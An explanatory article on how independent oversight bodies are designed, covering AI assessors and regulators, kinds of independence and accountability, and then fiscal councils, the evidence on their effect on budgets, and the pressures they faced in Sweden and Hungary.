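# Independent AI oversight bodies: how they are designed and what mandates they are given

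## What an AI oversight body is and what its mandate settles

An AI oversight body is an organisation that monitors, assesses or advises on AI systems or the companies that build them. Some are government offices. Others are expert panels, like the one the United Nations General Assembly set up, or private firms that work under contract. A few can give orders, but most can only report what they find. Each has a mandate, which is the written statement of what it must, may and may not do, together with the statute, decree or contract that contains that statement.

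*Foundations for the future* (Stix, 2021) distinguishes four types of institution for governing AI. Coordinators align other people's efforts, analysers collect information, developers draft policy, and investigators check whether companies and governments obey the rules. Stix expected real bodies to mix these roles, and warned that institutions are hard to change once they exist. When the paper appeared, governments had founded few such institutions and the European Union's AI Act was only a proposal.

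### Monitoring, advising and assessing

Most of an AI oversight body's work is monitoring, advising or assessing. Monitoring means keeping track of AI systems in use and the incidents they cause. Advising means recommending a course of action to whoever makes the decision. Assessing means testing a system, or a developer's claim about it, against a standard. A regulator may do all three, and can also make binding rules and punish those who break them.

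An assessment by the security firm Irregular of GPT-6 Astra, a model that OpenAI built in 2026, shows the difference. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model had an average success rate of 100% on simulated network attacks, compared with 94% for OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The rates were 100% and 85% for finding and exploiting software flaws, and 52% and 51% for evasion tasks. An assessor's job ends with a conclusion like Irregular's, that offensive use of the model could pose a meaningful risk to real systems.

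An adviser might use Irregular's finding to urge a minister to speed up security repairs on government networks or to ask OpenAI for a delay, but the minister would not have to do either. A regulator could itself act on the finding. Sunstein (2026), in *The AI Regulatory Commission*, proposes an American regulator that could investigate, demand regular reports from AI companies, write rules, impose civil penalties and issue emergency orders against imminent or catastrophic threats. Sunstein leaves open whether the regulator should also license companies.

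Some designers want separate bodies to do these jobs. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) discusses private assessors that a government licenses or designates to check AI systems. The paper treats an assessor's findings as "evidence, not verdicts", leaving regulators, courts, insurers and buyers to decide what a result means for a model's release or use. It also says that those who write the standards should not test systems, and that those who license assessors should not carry out assessments themselves. A body that tests models against its own standard has little reason to look for flaws in that standard.

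### Before the fact and after it

Ex ante assessment means judging a system, plan or policy before it takes effect, and ex post assessment means judging results afterwards through monitoring, audit or incident investigation. Public finance uses both. Fiscal councils, which are publicly funded bodies that check a government's budget plans and forecasts, work largely ex ante. State auditors work largely ex post. They normally examine how a government carried out a policy rather than the policy itself, under the *Mexico Declaration on SAI Independence* (2019), which INTOSAI, the world association of state auditors, first endorsed in 2007.

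For AI, the dividing line is usually a model's release. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, proposed that companies submit their most capable models to a new American standards body up to thirty days before release, to be tested for dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive capabilities. Testing before release can prevent harm, but the assessor must then predict how people will use a system that nobody has yet used outside the company, and tests can support only some of those predictions.

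An ex post assessor can examine how a system is used, but comes too late to prevent harm already done. An early assessment soon goes out of date. Kalkar and colleagues would limit each finding to one version of a system in one setting, since the same model may need an outside check when it screens job applicants but not when it drafts emails. They put the average gap between a leading laboratory's model releases at about two months, so a body that assessed one model a year would cover roughly one release in six. They therefore think checks should continue after deployment and draw on incident reports.

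### Why independence is wanted

The clearest reason for independent oversight is conflict of interest. A developer that tests its own product gains from a good result, and so does an assessor who hopes the developer will hire it again. Kalkar and colleagues compare this with credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid agencies to grade their securities and could go to another agency if the first didn't give them the top grade. Investors continued to rely on the grades after they stopped reflecting the risk.

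Short horizons are a different problem, because they distort the judgement even of people who have nothing to hide. The Resolution Foundation's *The OBR 15 years on* (2026) argues that budget rules need unbiased outside forecasts because governments have a political incentive to tax less or spend more than is necessary. AI companies face comparable commercial pressure. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) observes that each company can slow its own pace but not its rivals', so they all move faster than any of them thinks wise.

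A specialist body could also pool expertise that police departments, courts and other buyers of AI often lack. Few buyers can evaluate a model, just as few legislators can evaluate a budget forecast. Astrachan, Kharel and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Criminal Justice*, describe police departments and courts that adopt AI tools without the staff to evaluate them. A Seattle prosecutor who decided against accepting police reports drafted by AI told them that the vendor, Axon, had refused to share figures on how often its tool fabricates information.

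It is hard to find assessors who are both expert and independent. The people able to test the most capable models mostly work for the companies that build them or move in the same circles. Kalkar and colleagues worry that assessors drawn from this group will share its ideas about which risks matter.

### Four kinds of independence

A body can be independent in some respects but not others. Even state auditors, who set out eight principles of independence in their INTOSAI declaration, concede there that none of them meets every provision. For AI bodies, it helps to distinguish four kinds of independence.

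Legal independence depends on the founding instrument and the rules for dismissing the people in charge. The auditors' declaration calls for detailed legislation, long fixed terms and a removal process that keeps the head independent of the executive. Such a removal process has become much harder to arrange in the United States. On June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court held in *Trump v. Slaughter* that Congress may not bar the President from dismissing members of the Federal Trade Commission without cause. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) concludes that the President can now probably dismiss the members of dozens of similar commissions at will. The Federal Reserve kept its protection in a separate ruling the same day.

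The Court based its reasoning on executive power, such as issuing binding regulations or suing companies in the government's name. Congress is therefore least able to protect members of an American AI agency from dismissal when the agency has strong powers. It is less clear whether Congress can protect members of a body that only studies and advises, because the Court declined to say where executive power ends. Sunstein favours an independent AI commission in principle but thinks it unlikely that Congress could create one. He suggests that a President might publicly promise to dismiss members only for cause, though no court could enforce that promise.

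An oversight body's power is easy to confuse with its independence. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026), which scores countries' AI rules, rates the two on a single scale, with the top mark for a body that has strong statutory independence and comprehensive authority to make rules, investigate and enforce. That scale has no natural place for an independent adviser with no powers, or for a powerful agency whose head a president can dismiss at will.

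Financial independence depends on who pays and whether they can stop paying. A body funded by industry can still be independent. Companies in the United States pay compulsory fees to fund the board that oversees their auditors. Kalkar and colleagues propose something similar for AI, in which developers would pay into a mandatory fund and a separate administrator would choose the assessor. This design would protect independence because a developer could neither withhold the money nor choose who receives it. Public funding needs protection too, and the INTOSAI declaration gives state auditors a right to appeal to the legislature if their resources fall short.

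An oversight body has informational independence when it has a right to the information it needs, rather than relying on the goodwill of those it examines. State auditors claim this right. Bodies that examine frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of the day, have mostly depended on developers' permission. *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, Council on Foreign Relations, 2026) describes access that companies grant at their own discretion, under a non-disclosure agreement and one release at a time. A developer can then shape a finding by withholding evidence. To counter this, Kalkar and colleagues propose letting assessors report "insufficient evidence" as a valid result and having a neutral arbitrator make the final decision on disputed requests.

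Even a duty to hand over records helps only if it applies to whoever holds them. When Michigan's state auditor asked the state's unemployment agency for data on an automated system, the agency relied on an outside developer to produce the data and failed to supply complete and timely records.

Operational independence is the freedom to choose methods, staff and conclusions, and to publish, without approval from politicians or from those under assessment. Companies have a fair claim to protect trade secrets, but this need not give them a veto over publication. Under Kalkar and colleagues' scheme, the full report would go to the company and to the body that supervises assessors, and every assessment would also produce a public statement of its scope, overall result and limitations. Operational independence depends on the other three. For example, an assessor that needs a company's goodwill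 to get access to its next model has a reason to be cautious in what it publishes about the current one.

### Six questions to put to a mandate

The answers to six questions describe most of what matters about an oversight body:

1. When was it founded, and by what instrument?
2. Which tasks does it have?
3. What can it see, and does it see it by right or by favour?
4. Who pays for it, and who appoints and dismisses its leaders?
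5. Can it publish without anyone's permission?
6. What has to happen after it reports a finding?

The last question is the easiest to neglect, because a body can be fully independent and still change nothing. Rosenbacke and colleagues write that in AI, the ability to build, the ability to check and the authority to stop belong to different parties, with no structure to connect them. Outside evaluators can examine a system and issue warnings, but they cannot stop its release.

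A "comply or explain" duty, which falls between a warning and an order, requires the recipient of a body's finding to follow it or state publicly why not. A weaker form requires only a response. The Government Accountability Office, which audits for the US Congress, makes recommendations that are not binding. Astrachan and colleagues attribute much of its influence to its reputation and to the requirement that agencies respond. They also found that purely advisory committees are quick to set up but exposed to political turnover.

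A mandate may also set how serious a finding must be before anyone has to act. Kalkar and colleagues describe a draft bill that the AI company Anthropic proposed to Congress. The government would step in under the bill only if an evaluation found an imminent catastrophic risk from an AI-enabled biological weapon, a cyberattack or a loss of control over a model, with the potential to kill 50 or more people or cause $1 billion in damage.

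### The objection from accountability

Economists on fiscal councils and researchers who test AI models influence what governments do, but voters cannot remove them as they can a minister. In Britain, the argument over this kind of influence has centred on the Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR), the fiscal council that produces the official forecasts behind each budget. Nigel Farage, the leader of the Reform party, says the OBR is "effectively dictating to elected politicians". *Fiscal watchdogs, pluralist democracy, technocracy and evidence based policy* (Wren-Lewis, 2026) quotes this charge to rebut it.

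*Is the Office for Budget Responsibility anti-democratic?* (Merlo and Leung, 2025) makes the complaint more carefully. It accepts the democratic case for a fiscal council, which is that the council gives parliament and the public the means to contest a government's figures. But the OBR has to choose models and assumptions, and those choices affect which policies look affordable. If nobody can credibly estimate a policy's effect on growth, ministers may drop it. Some of the government's advantage in knowledge over the public then passes to the experts instead of disappearing.

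An AI assessor exercises similar influence when it chooses what to test for. Kalkar and colleagues object that American laws and bills on independent assessment concentrate on catastrophic risks from frontier models and neglect more common harms. They want lawmakers, not assessors, to decide which risks call for intervention. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy expect the public to distrust a body that measures the risks companies and security agencies fear while nobody examines AI's effects on jobs, privacy or inequality.

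The usual reply is that an advisory body doesn't make the decisions. Wren-Lewis points out that a British government may ignore the OBR's forecast, or base its budget on a more optimistic one and explain why. A commentary from the Institute for Fiscal Studies, a London research institute, warns against handing more budget decisions to technocrats because such decisions are inherently political, but it too sees an important distinction between advising and deciding.

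The reply is correct about the law but weak about the politics. Wren-Lewis partly concedes this, because he accepts that ignoring the OBR is politically very difficult, as Liz Truss's government discovered when the markets reacted badly to its tax cuts. He says the public and the markets believe the OBR over ministers, with good reason in his view, because it is far more likely to be right. He may be right, but competence does not make the experts answerable to anyone, and an adviser that no government can safely ignore has something close to a veto.

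Merlo and Leung offer a better defence. Experts on a fiscal council mostly share a goal, such as stable debt, and disagree about how to reach it. Politicians should settle disagreements about the goals themselves, and should say openly where they disagree with the experts instead of hiding behind them. This argument works well for questions like whether an AI model can break into a network, but badly for how much risk is worth accepting in exchange for a model's benefits. Anyone who sets the pass mark for a safety test answers that second question in doing so.

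The reply also assumes that an elected official makes the final decision. With frontier AI, companies often decide whether to release a model, so an assessor who only advises leaves that decision to executives, who are also unelected.

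## How fiscal councils work and whether they change budgets

Fiscal councils have no power over taxes, spending or borrowing. Economists have developed a theory of how the councils could still reduce borrowing, and have tested it on budget data from dozens of countries.

### Deficit bias

Deficit bias is the tendency of governments to borrow more than is good for the public over time. Borrowing in nearly every year, and not just in recessions, is probably a sign of it. VoxEU's *Debunking fiscal alchemy*, a summary by the economists Roel Beetsma and Xavier Debrun of their own research, covers 22 rich economies where deficits became much more common after the 1960s. Thirteen of the 22 governments were on course to run a deficit in every year from 2009 to 2017.

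*The Functions and Impact of Fiscal Councils* (Debrun, Kinda and colleagues, 2013), a study by International Monetary Fund (IMF) staff, gives several causes of excessive deficits. Different groups compete for the same tax revenue, and each gets the full benefit of its own spending but bears only part of the cost. A government that may lose the next election worries less about debts its successor will have to repay. Many voters also don't see that a tax cut today means higher taxes or lower spending later, which economists call fiscal illusion.

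A country can try to limit deficits by capping them in law, by handing the decision to an unelected body, or by setting up a fiscal council, a watchdog that relies on persuasion. Legal caps are common but rigid. A deep recession can force a government to suspend them, and an optimistic forecast can make a budget appear to comply when it doesn't. Many countries let central banks control interest rates, but none has given an independent body similar control of its deficit. Debrun and colleagues explain that deficits determine who pays and who benefits, including across generations, so voters expect elected politicians to decide them. Politicians who gain from borrowing also don't want to give up the power to borrow.

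### How a report could reduce borrowing

Beetsma and Debrun (2016), in *Fiscal Councils*, model how a fiscal council's persuasion might work. In their model, voters want a competent government but cannot observe competence directly. Good services and low taxes could come from competence, luck or borrowing. An incompetent government can therefore borrow to look competent, and a competent one has a reason to borrow too, so that it doesn't look worse by comparison. A council's report helps voters tell how much of a good result came from borrowing.

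In the model, this leads voters to elect competent governments more often. It also leads governments of every kind to run deficits closer to the ideal level, because borrowing no longer improves their reputation as much. This effect on deficits occurs even if no one loses an election, as long as politicians expect voters to find out.

A model much cruder than Beetsma and Debrun's illustrates the incentive. Suppose a government borrows an amount b. Each unit brings an electoral gain g unless the council exposes the borrowing, which happens with probability q, so the total expected gain is g(1 − q)b. Borrowing also has a cost to the government, cb²/2, which rises faster than the amount borrowed. The government borrows until the expected gain from one more unit, g(1 − q), equals its cost, cb, so it chooses b = g(1 − q)/c.

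With g = 2 and c = 1, a government borrows 2 if it faces no council. If a council cannot forbid borrowing but has an even chance of exposing it (q = 0.5), the government borrows 1.

The illustration assumes that the public hears the council, understands it and cares. If a council detects all the borrowing but reaches only one voter in five, q is effectively about 0.2, and borrowing falls only to 1.6. The most doubtful assumption is that voters care. Beetsma, Debrun and Sloof (2017) extend the theory in *The Political Economy of Fiscal Transparency and Independent Fiscal Councils* and find that a council reduces debt only if voters care enough about competence. Where other considerations decide elections, a council can make the bias worse.

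Beetsma and Debrun also scored existing councils on how well their design equipped them to inform the public. A council scored higher if it was politically independent, could publish freely, dealt directly with those who prepare the budget, and had a mandate covering things a government could otherwise hide. By this measure, almost two thirds of councils were relatively well designed.

### What councils do

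A budget depends on forecasts of the economy and tax revenue. An optimistic forecast lets a government plan more spending without projecting a larger deficit. Some councils prevent this by producing the forecast themselves. Belgium's Federal Planning Bureau prepares the economic forecast for the budget, and the government is legally required to use it. Elsewhere the finance ministry makes the forecast and the council assesses or formally endorses it. An assessment can come too late to affect the budget. The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025), a set of fact sheets on the EU's fiscal institutions, notes that Austria's Fiscal Advisory Council assesses the budget forecast only after parliament has adopted the budget.

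Many councils also check whether governments obey numerical limits on deficits, debt or spending. *Independent fiscal institutions* (Caldera Sánchez, Garda and colleagues, 2024) puts the share at around 60% in the countries of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich states. These checks often require judgement, because some rules apply to the deficit after removing the effects of the business cycle, which economists can only estimate, and others have escape clauses for emergencies. Rules also help the councils, because they can measure the budget against a limit they did not choose.

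Just over half of the institutions cost policies, estimating how much a measure would add to spending or take from revenue. This work needs the most staff, and the institutions that do it include some of the largest, such as those of the United States, South Korea and the Netherlands. Some also cost parties' election promises so that voters can compare them.

Long-run projections cover costs that an annual budget leaves out, such as pensions for an ageing population. Austria's council projects 50 years ahead, and the Belgian bureau to 2070. Councils can do this with few staff, but only if their mandate allows it. The mandate of France's High Council of Public Finance typically confines it to a four-year horizon, which is far too short to judge whether a pension system is affordable.

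Comply-or-explain duties vary widely in strength. Austria's government has committed to answering the Fiscal Advisory Council, but the council told the European Commission that the official reply in 2024 took more than two months and drew little media attention. Belgium's government has no duty to respond to the Planning Bureau's assessments. Beetsma, Debrun and colleagues (2018) found in *Independent Fiscal Councils* that comply-or-explain duties were more common among newer councils and had produced mixed results so far. If a government can meet the duty with a brief explanation that nobody reads, it has little reason to change its budget.

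### The OECD principles

In 2014 the OECD adopted 22 principles for fiscal councils and parliamentary budget offices. The OECD's *Lessons learned from other jurisdictions*, written to advise Northern Ireland's legislature, sets out these principles and problems the OECD found when it reviewed existing councils.

Under the principles on independence, governments or parliaments should choose a council's leaders for their expertise, not their party. The law should set how long leaders serve, how many terms they may have and the grounds for dismissing them. Their terms should preferably not follow the electoral cycle. The council should hire its own staff, choose its own work within its mandate, publish reports in its own name and have no part in making policy.

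The principles say funding must match the council's tasks, and they recommend commitments that last several years. In practice, councils' budgets are generally less protected than those of state auditors. Some governments set up councils with only one or two staff, mainly for administrative work, and expected the members to do the research. These councils' opinions tended to depend on individual members' interests and personalities. Slovenia's law capped its council at four expert staff until a reform in April 2025.

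The law should guarantee fiscal councils full and timely access to information, including the methods and assumptions behind the budget, and define any exceptions. Yet 28% of the institutions in the OECD's data had no formal right to information and typically relied on good relations with officials. Even a legal right can fail if it is vague, because a government can argue that it covers only what the government chooses to share. The OECD therefore recommends that the law name the data a council should receive and provide a way to settle disputes. Canada's Parliamentary Budget Officer can petition the speakers of both houses of parliament, who may compel the government to hand over the information. Austria's council has a legal right to information but reports that it still has to collect some of it informally.

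### Evidence on deficits

The main source for comparing councils is a dataset the IMF first published in 2014. *Fiscal Council Dataset* (Alonso, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) lists 54 councils at the end of 2024, more than three times as many as at the time of the global financial crisis. To qualify, a council must be a permanent body with an official mandate to assess fiscal policy publicly and free of partisan influence. It must also broadly meet the OECD principles and be visibly active, for example by keeping its website up to date. Councils range in size from three staff to more than 200.

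The dataset records many features only as present or absent, and it covers legal arrangements rather than how well they work. Two councils can therefore look the same even if ministries routinely ignore one council's data requests and fulfill all of the other's. This makes it harder to detect effects that depend on how a council operates in practice.

Debrun and colleagues used an early version of the dataset to analyze 901 yearly observations from 58 countries between 1990 and 2011. About half of the countries established a council in that time. They tested whether countries with councils had a better primary balance (government revenue minus non-interest spending), controlling for the previous year's balance, public debt, the state of the economy and the strength of fiscal rules. Having a council made no statistically significant difference, but several kinds of council were associated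 with better balances.

| Type of council | Difference in primary balance (% of GDP) | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Any fiscal council | 0.54 | No |
| Budget has legal safeguards | 0.39 | No |
| High media impact | 0.90 | Yes |
| Legally independent | 0.93 | Yes |
| Assesses forecasts | 1.29 | Yes |
| Costs policies | 1.36 | Yes |
| Monitors fiscal rules | 1.52 | Yes |

These results fit the theory, since independence and publicity should both make exposure more likely. But the features tend to occur together. The correlation between legal independence and high media impact is 0.89, so the study cannot show which of them matters.

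The estimates also look too large. In this study, about 83% of one year's balance carries over to the next. The estimate for monitoring fiscal rules therefore implies an improvement of 1.5% of GDP at first and almost 9% eventually, if debt and everything else stay the same. A body that only publishes reports seems very unlikely to achieve that. The estimate probably also reflects other differences between the countries.

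### Evidence on forecasts and fiscal rules

Forecasts are a fairer test because councils work on them directly. Debrun and colleagues compared forecasts with outcomes in 26 countries from 1998 to 2010. Where a council existed, official forecasts of the primary balance were less optimistic by about 0.8% of GDP, and their average error was smaller by a similar amount. Growth forecasts were also more accurate, but not clearly less optimistic. The comparison did not adjust for lasting differences between countries, such as a long tradition of cautious budgeting.

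Beetsma and colleagues studied 27 EU countries, in effect comparing each country with itself before and after its council began work and removing changes that affected all the countries in the same year. The error in primary balance forecasts was smaller with a council by about 1.1% of GDP, which is roughly two thirds of the average error. This result is statistically significant only at the 10% level. The evidence that councils made these forecasts less optimistic was weaker still, and councils had no clear effect on the accuracy or optimism of growth forecasts.

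The same study looked at whether governments kept within their fiscal rules, measuring the gap between the limit and the actual figure for 35 rules on deficits and spending. Governments did better by about 1% of GDP when they had a council. The effect was no longer significant once the study accounted for errors in the budget forecast, which suggests that councils improve compliance largely by getting governments to forecast more honestly. The study found no such effect for limits on total debt, which changes slowly and is exposed to shocks outside governments' control.

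Budget forecasts were more optimistic where fiscal rules were stricter. Governments under a tight limit may be using optimistic forecasts to appear to comply, which would make a council more useful where rules are strict. But Beetsma and colleagues warn that a government that can no longer do this may turn to creative accounting instead, which they could not detect with their data.

### Do disciplined governments create councils?

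Governments often choose whether to have a council, and those that already intend to borrow less may be more willing to create one because they lose less by it. In the illustration above, a government with c = 4 finds borrowing more costly than one with c = 1. It borrows 0.5 without a council and 0.25 with one, if q is again 0.5. The council reduces its net gain from borrowing by 0.375, compared with 1.5 for the government with c = 1.

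Suppose that creating a council also earns either government a benefit worth 1, perhaps because lenders trust a government with a council more. Only the disciplined government will create one. An economist comparing the two countries will find borrowing of 0.25 in the country with a council and 2 in the country without. The gap is 1.75, but the council is responsible for only 0.25 of it.

Debrun and colleagues acknowledge this problem and describe their results as correlations. Comparing each country with itself solves part of the problem, but it doesn't account for a change of attitude within a country. A new government that wants to reduce the deficit might create a council and start producing realistic forecasts at about the same time. Beetsma and colleagues looked for an outside factor that would lead countries to create councils without otherwise affecting their forecasts, but found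 no suitable one.

EU law offers a better test, because it required many governments to set up independent monitoring whether or not they wanted it. Beetsma and colleagues tried to compare councils created under this requirement with those that governments set up on their own initiative, but had too few cases to find reliable differences. Even a clear difference would be hard to interpret. The OECD warns in its principles against imposing models from abroad, because a council needs support across the political spectrum. A council that a government accepted reluctantly may lack that support and be weaker as a result.

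The effect of councils shows up more clearly in budget forecasts than in growth forecasts, which is some evidence that the councils themselves make a difference. Banks and international organisations publish their own growth forecasts, so a government that exaggerates growth is easy to catch. Few outsiders can forecast a government's budget in detail, so a council adds more there. If governments had simply become more prudent, they would probably have made both kinds of forecast more cautious.

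Caldera Sánchez and colleagues cite later studies that link councils to smaller deficits in the EU and to a lower risk of government default. Selection could explain some of these links too. Well-designed councils probably make budget forecasts more accurate. It is much less certain that they reduce deficits, and nobody has a reliable estimate of the size of any reduction.

### New duties in the European Union

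The EU has nevertheless given its councils more to do. Directive 2024/1265, which member states had until the end of 2025 to write into national law, sets out safeguards for councils' independence, tasks for them and a comply-or-explain duty. According to the European Commission's *Independent Fiscal Institutions* (2026), the tasks include assessing whether the country's budget framework is consistent and effective, and taking part in parliamentary hearings. Councils also have a role in the medium-term budget plans that governments submit under the new EU rules, but this role does not become compulsory until 2032.

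The directive also required the European Commission to report on councils' capacity by the end of 2025 and every five years after that, with a view to minimum standards. The Commission published *Capacity and tasks of independent fiscal institutions in the EU* (2025) that December, along with the fact sheets, which cover 31 institutions in 26 of the 27 member states. Poland, the exception, was still setting up its council.

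Austria's two institutions show how hard it would be to write a common standard, since a minimum budget would be a poor test of whether either can work independently. The Fiscal Advisory Council had a budget of about €126,000 in 2024 and considered it comfortable, because the central bank employs its staff and provides its offices. The bank also has to approve new appointments. The Austrian Institute of Economic Research, which produces the economic forecast, has almost 19 staff for this and related work and gets about 40% of its funding from sources such as membership fees and contract research.

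Fiscal councils in the EU have taken on more duties, but this has not yet made governments respond. In a mid-2026 survey, the EU IFI Network, the association of these councils, found that many of its members were doing more than the rules required. It also found recurring problems with spending limits and defence costs that governments had not yet corrected.

### Watchdogs or advocates

The OECD's *Creating champions of fiscal sustainability* (2026) argues that fiscal councils need to do more than check compliance with rules when public debt is at record levels and the costs of ageing and defence are rising. Comply-or-explain duties can make a government justify its forecasts but not plan for the long term. The OECD therefore calls on councils to become "fiscal advocates" that focus on the largest long-term problems, address the public in plain language and show what would happen under different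 policies.

The OECD has built an index of how well fiscal councils are placed to inform the public. It combines independence, range of analysis, communications staff and methods, and public attention, which the OECD estimated from Google data on news coverage and searches. The Canadian and US budget offices and the Dutch and British councils score among the highest. One group of councils had reasonably well-developed communications but still got very little attention.

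The objection to fiscal advocacy is that it endangers neutrality. The OECD's own principles favour keeping councils out of policymaking "to avoid even the perception of partisanship". The OECD answers that a fiscal advocate sets out the likely consequences of several options, including doing nothing, without recommending any of them, and says openly that it has no preference. When Canada's budget office analysed pension changes, for example, it estimated their cost compared with the existing system and neither praised nor criticised them.

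That answer works for a single estimate like the Canadian one, but less well for the campaign the OECD has in mind. The OECD wants councils to help create the political will to act on debt, which presumes that action is needed. Most people may agree that debt should be sustainable, but they disagree about how quickly to reduce it and what to give up in return. A council that keeps warning about the cost of inaction can appear to take a side in that dispute, even if it never recommends a tax or a spending cut.

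The OECD replies that silence is risky too, because a council that avoids the main issues may become irrelevant and lose public support. Both risks affect a council's influence over the government. Speaking out may help it reach more voters, but some who want higher spending may stop trusting it. Advocacy will reduce borrowing only if the larger audience makes up for the lost trust.

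## Fiscal councils under political pressure: Sweden, Hungary and the United Kingdom

Fiscal councils depend on the governments they criticise for their money and usually for their legal existence. This dependence is a problem because, as Calmfors (2012) describes in *The Swedish Fiscal Policy Council*, a government gains by founding a council, which signals that it means to be responsible, but has a reason to weaken the council once it starts to criticise the government's policies.

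In late 2010, politicians in Sweden and Hungary threatened their fiscal councils' funding within weeks of each other. Sweden's council survived, even though it had much less legal protection than Hungary's, which lost its staff by the end of the year. Lars Calmfors and George Kopits, who chaired the councils at the time, wrote the fullest accounts of the disputes, so these accounts mostly give the councils' side. In 2022, British ministers left the Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR), the UK's fiscal council, intact but announced a large package of tax cuts without involving it.

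### Sweden

Sweden's government set up the Fiscal Policy Council in 2007, when the budget had a surplus of 3.6% of GDP. The country had adopted strict budget rules after a crisis in the early 1990s, when the deficit reached 11.2% of GDP, but no emergency prompted the council. The idea came from a commission that studied how Sweden would manage its budget if it adopted the euro, and it survived after voters rejected the currency in a 2003 referendum. Anders Borg, then chief economist of the conservative Moderates, argued for a council that year and set one up after he became finance minister in 2006. All three opposition parties voted against it. The Social Democrats said that elected representatives, not experts, should evaluate the government's policies.

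The council's legal basis was an ordinance, which the government can rewrite without a vote in parliament. The government also appointed the council's members, and each year a senior finance ministry official discussed its performance with its head as a basis for setting its budget. In 2011 the council had five staff and an annual budget of less than €1 million. Most of its members were academics who also held full-time university posts.

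With these resources, the council had to judge whether public finances were sustainable, whether the government was meeting its budget targets and whether fiscal policy suited the state of the economy. Its remit also covered employment, growth and how well ministers justified their policies. It could do all this only because other Swedish agencies already produced forecasts and costings.

The council had one useful safeguard, in that it proposed its own new members. It published the names before consulting ministers so that any rejection would be public. The government accepted all its nominees in the council's first four years.

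The council judged most of the government's fiscal policy favourably. Their sharpest disagreement was over the 2009 recession, when the council wanted more stimulus than Borg did. Borg expressed dismay at having created a watchdog keener to intervene than the government. The government eventually gave local authorities temporary grants, as the council and others had recommended. But it paid the 2010 grants in December 2009 to reduce the risk of breaching its 2010 spending ceiling, and dismissed the council's criticism of doing so.

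In late 2010 the council published an open letter complaining that its resources did not match its remit and asking to answer to parliament instead of the government. Borg threatened to cut its funding because of what he called its "wild-grown activities". The press criticised him for this, and the IMF and the OECD praised the council's work. In February 2011 Borg began to praise it too and invited the opposition to talks. By April the three parties that had voted against the council in 2007 had agreed to support it and give it somewhat more money, with an implicit understanding that future changes would need cross-party agreement.

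The council's reputation was probably not the only reason it survived. Borg's coalition had lost its majority in the September 2010 election, which made a fight with the opposition riskier. A budget cut would also have done less damage than usual, since universities were in effect already paying for much of the members' work.

Some of the changes made in 2011 weakened the council. The new ordinance made sustainability and budget targets the council's main tasks and gave less priority to the timing of stimulus, on which the council had criticised the government. An official whom the government appoints took over control of the budget from the chair. The government also forbade the council to pay for members to be released from part of their university work, and a finance ministry official privately advised it to lower its ambitions. Calmfors believes the government wanted to limit how much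 work the members could do. Restrictions like these attract less press attention than a threatened budget cut and may do more harm.

A government can break its budget rules even if its fiscal council survives. In *The Government's application of the fiscal policy framework in 2025* (2025), the Swedish National Audit Office concluded that the government had not presented its fiscal policy transparently or kept to the rules. The government was clearly going to miss its surplus target in 2025 and 2026, and justified this partly by citing a cross-party agreement to borrow for defence and for support to Ukraine.

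### Hungary

Hungary had a much more obvious need for a council. Its deficit reached nearly 10% of GDP in 2006, the highest in the EU, and governments disguised the problem with optimistic forecasts and incomplete accounts. *Independent Fiscal Institutions: Developing Good Practices* (Kopits, 2011) describes what followed. The finance ministry drafted a law in 2007, but 18 meetings between the parties settled little. In October 2008 Hungary could no longer sell its bonds to investors and had to seek support from the IMF and the EU. Parliament passed the Fiscal Responsibility Law a month later as part of the rescue programme. The main opposition party, Fidesz, did not support the law, but parliament later elected the council's three members unanimously.

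On paper, the council was well protected. Members served a single nine-year term, longer than two parliamentary terms, and parliament could remove them only for cause. Nobody who had held political office or been active in a party in the previous four years could join. Public bodies had to give the council data within two weeks, even if the data were confidential. The council could not block a budget, but it had its own analysts, who built a model of the economy and estimated what bills would cost before parliament voted on them.

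The council soon annoyed governments of both left and right. Members of parliament proposed some 1,400 amendments to the 2010 budget. In three days the council's staff checked about 300 of them and found that the great majority broke a rule that new measures must not add to the deficit. When the Socialist government tried to stop reporting the profits and losses of state-owned companies, the council protested and the government backed down. Fidesz revived the proposal after winning the 2010 election, and parliament passed it.

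Fidesz, led by Viktor Orbán, now held two thirds of the seats, enough to amend the constitution. In November 2010, as MTI's *Fiscal Council says 2011 budget lacks transparency* (2010) reported, the council complained that the budget did not explain in enough detail how the government had reached its main figures. It also considered the medium-term projections grossly optimistic, because they assumed a flat income tax would help the economy far more than was likely.

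A Fidesz member of parliament then proposed cutting the council's funding to a tiny fraction of its request. WordDisk's *Fiscal council of Hungary*, an online encyclopaedia entry, describes a cut from 835 million forints to 10 million, or almost 99%. It is a weak source for the exact amounts, but they fit Kopits's description. The government followed by proposing to abolish the council's staff, change its membership and limit its task to giving a general opinion on the budget, including whether parliament should pass it. Ministers said the aim was to save money.

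More than 700 Hungarian academics and public figures signed a petition against the proposal. The heads of the Swedish, British and Dutch institutions protested in the *Financial Times*. One of them was Calmfors, whose own council's funding was under threat. The Hungarian parliament passed the changes despite these protests.

The Hungarian council's legal protections failed because they did not cover the steps the government took. Members had long terms and could not be dismissed arbitrarily, but this protected them only while their posts existed in the same form, and parliament rewrote the law that had created the posts. A right to data is of little use without staff to analyse it. Parliament voted on the council's budget each year and could amend the law by simple majority. Requiring a two-thirds majority would not have helped, because Fidesz had one. When the Constitutional Court struck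 down a tax on severance pay, parliament restricted the court's power over fiscal cases.

Fidesz failed to oust the governor of the central bank because the European Central Bank objected that this would breach the Maastricht Treaty. Kopits concludes that probably only minimum standards set by the EU could have saved the council. The comparison supports him, since the same government attacked both institutions at about the same time. But a government has more to fear from a fight with a central bank, which sets interest rates, than with a body that publishes reports. The EU had no such standards for fiscal councils in 2010, though its 2024 directive sets some.

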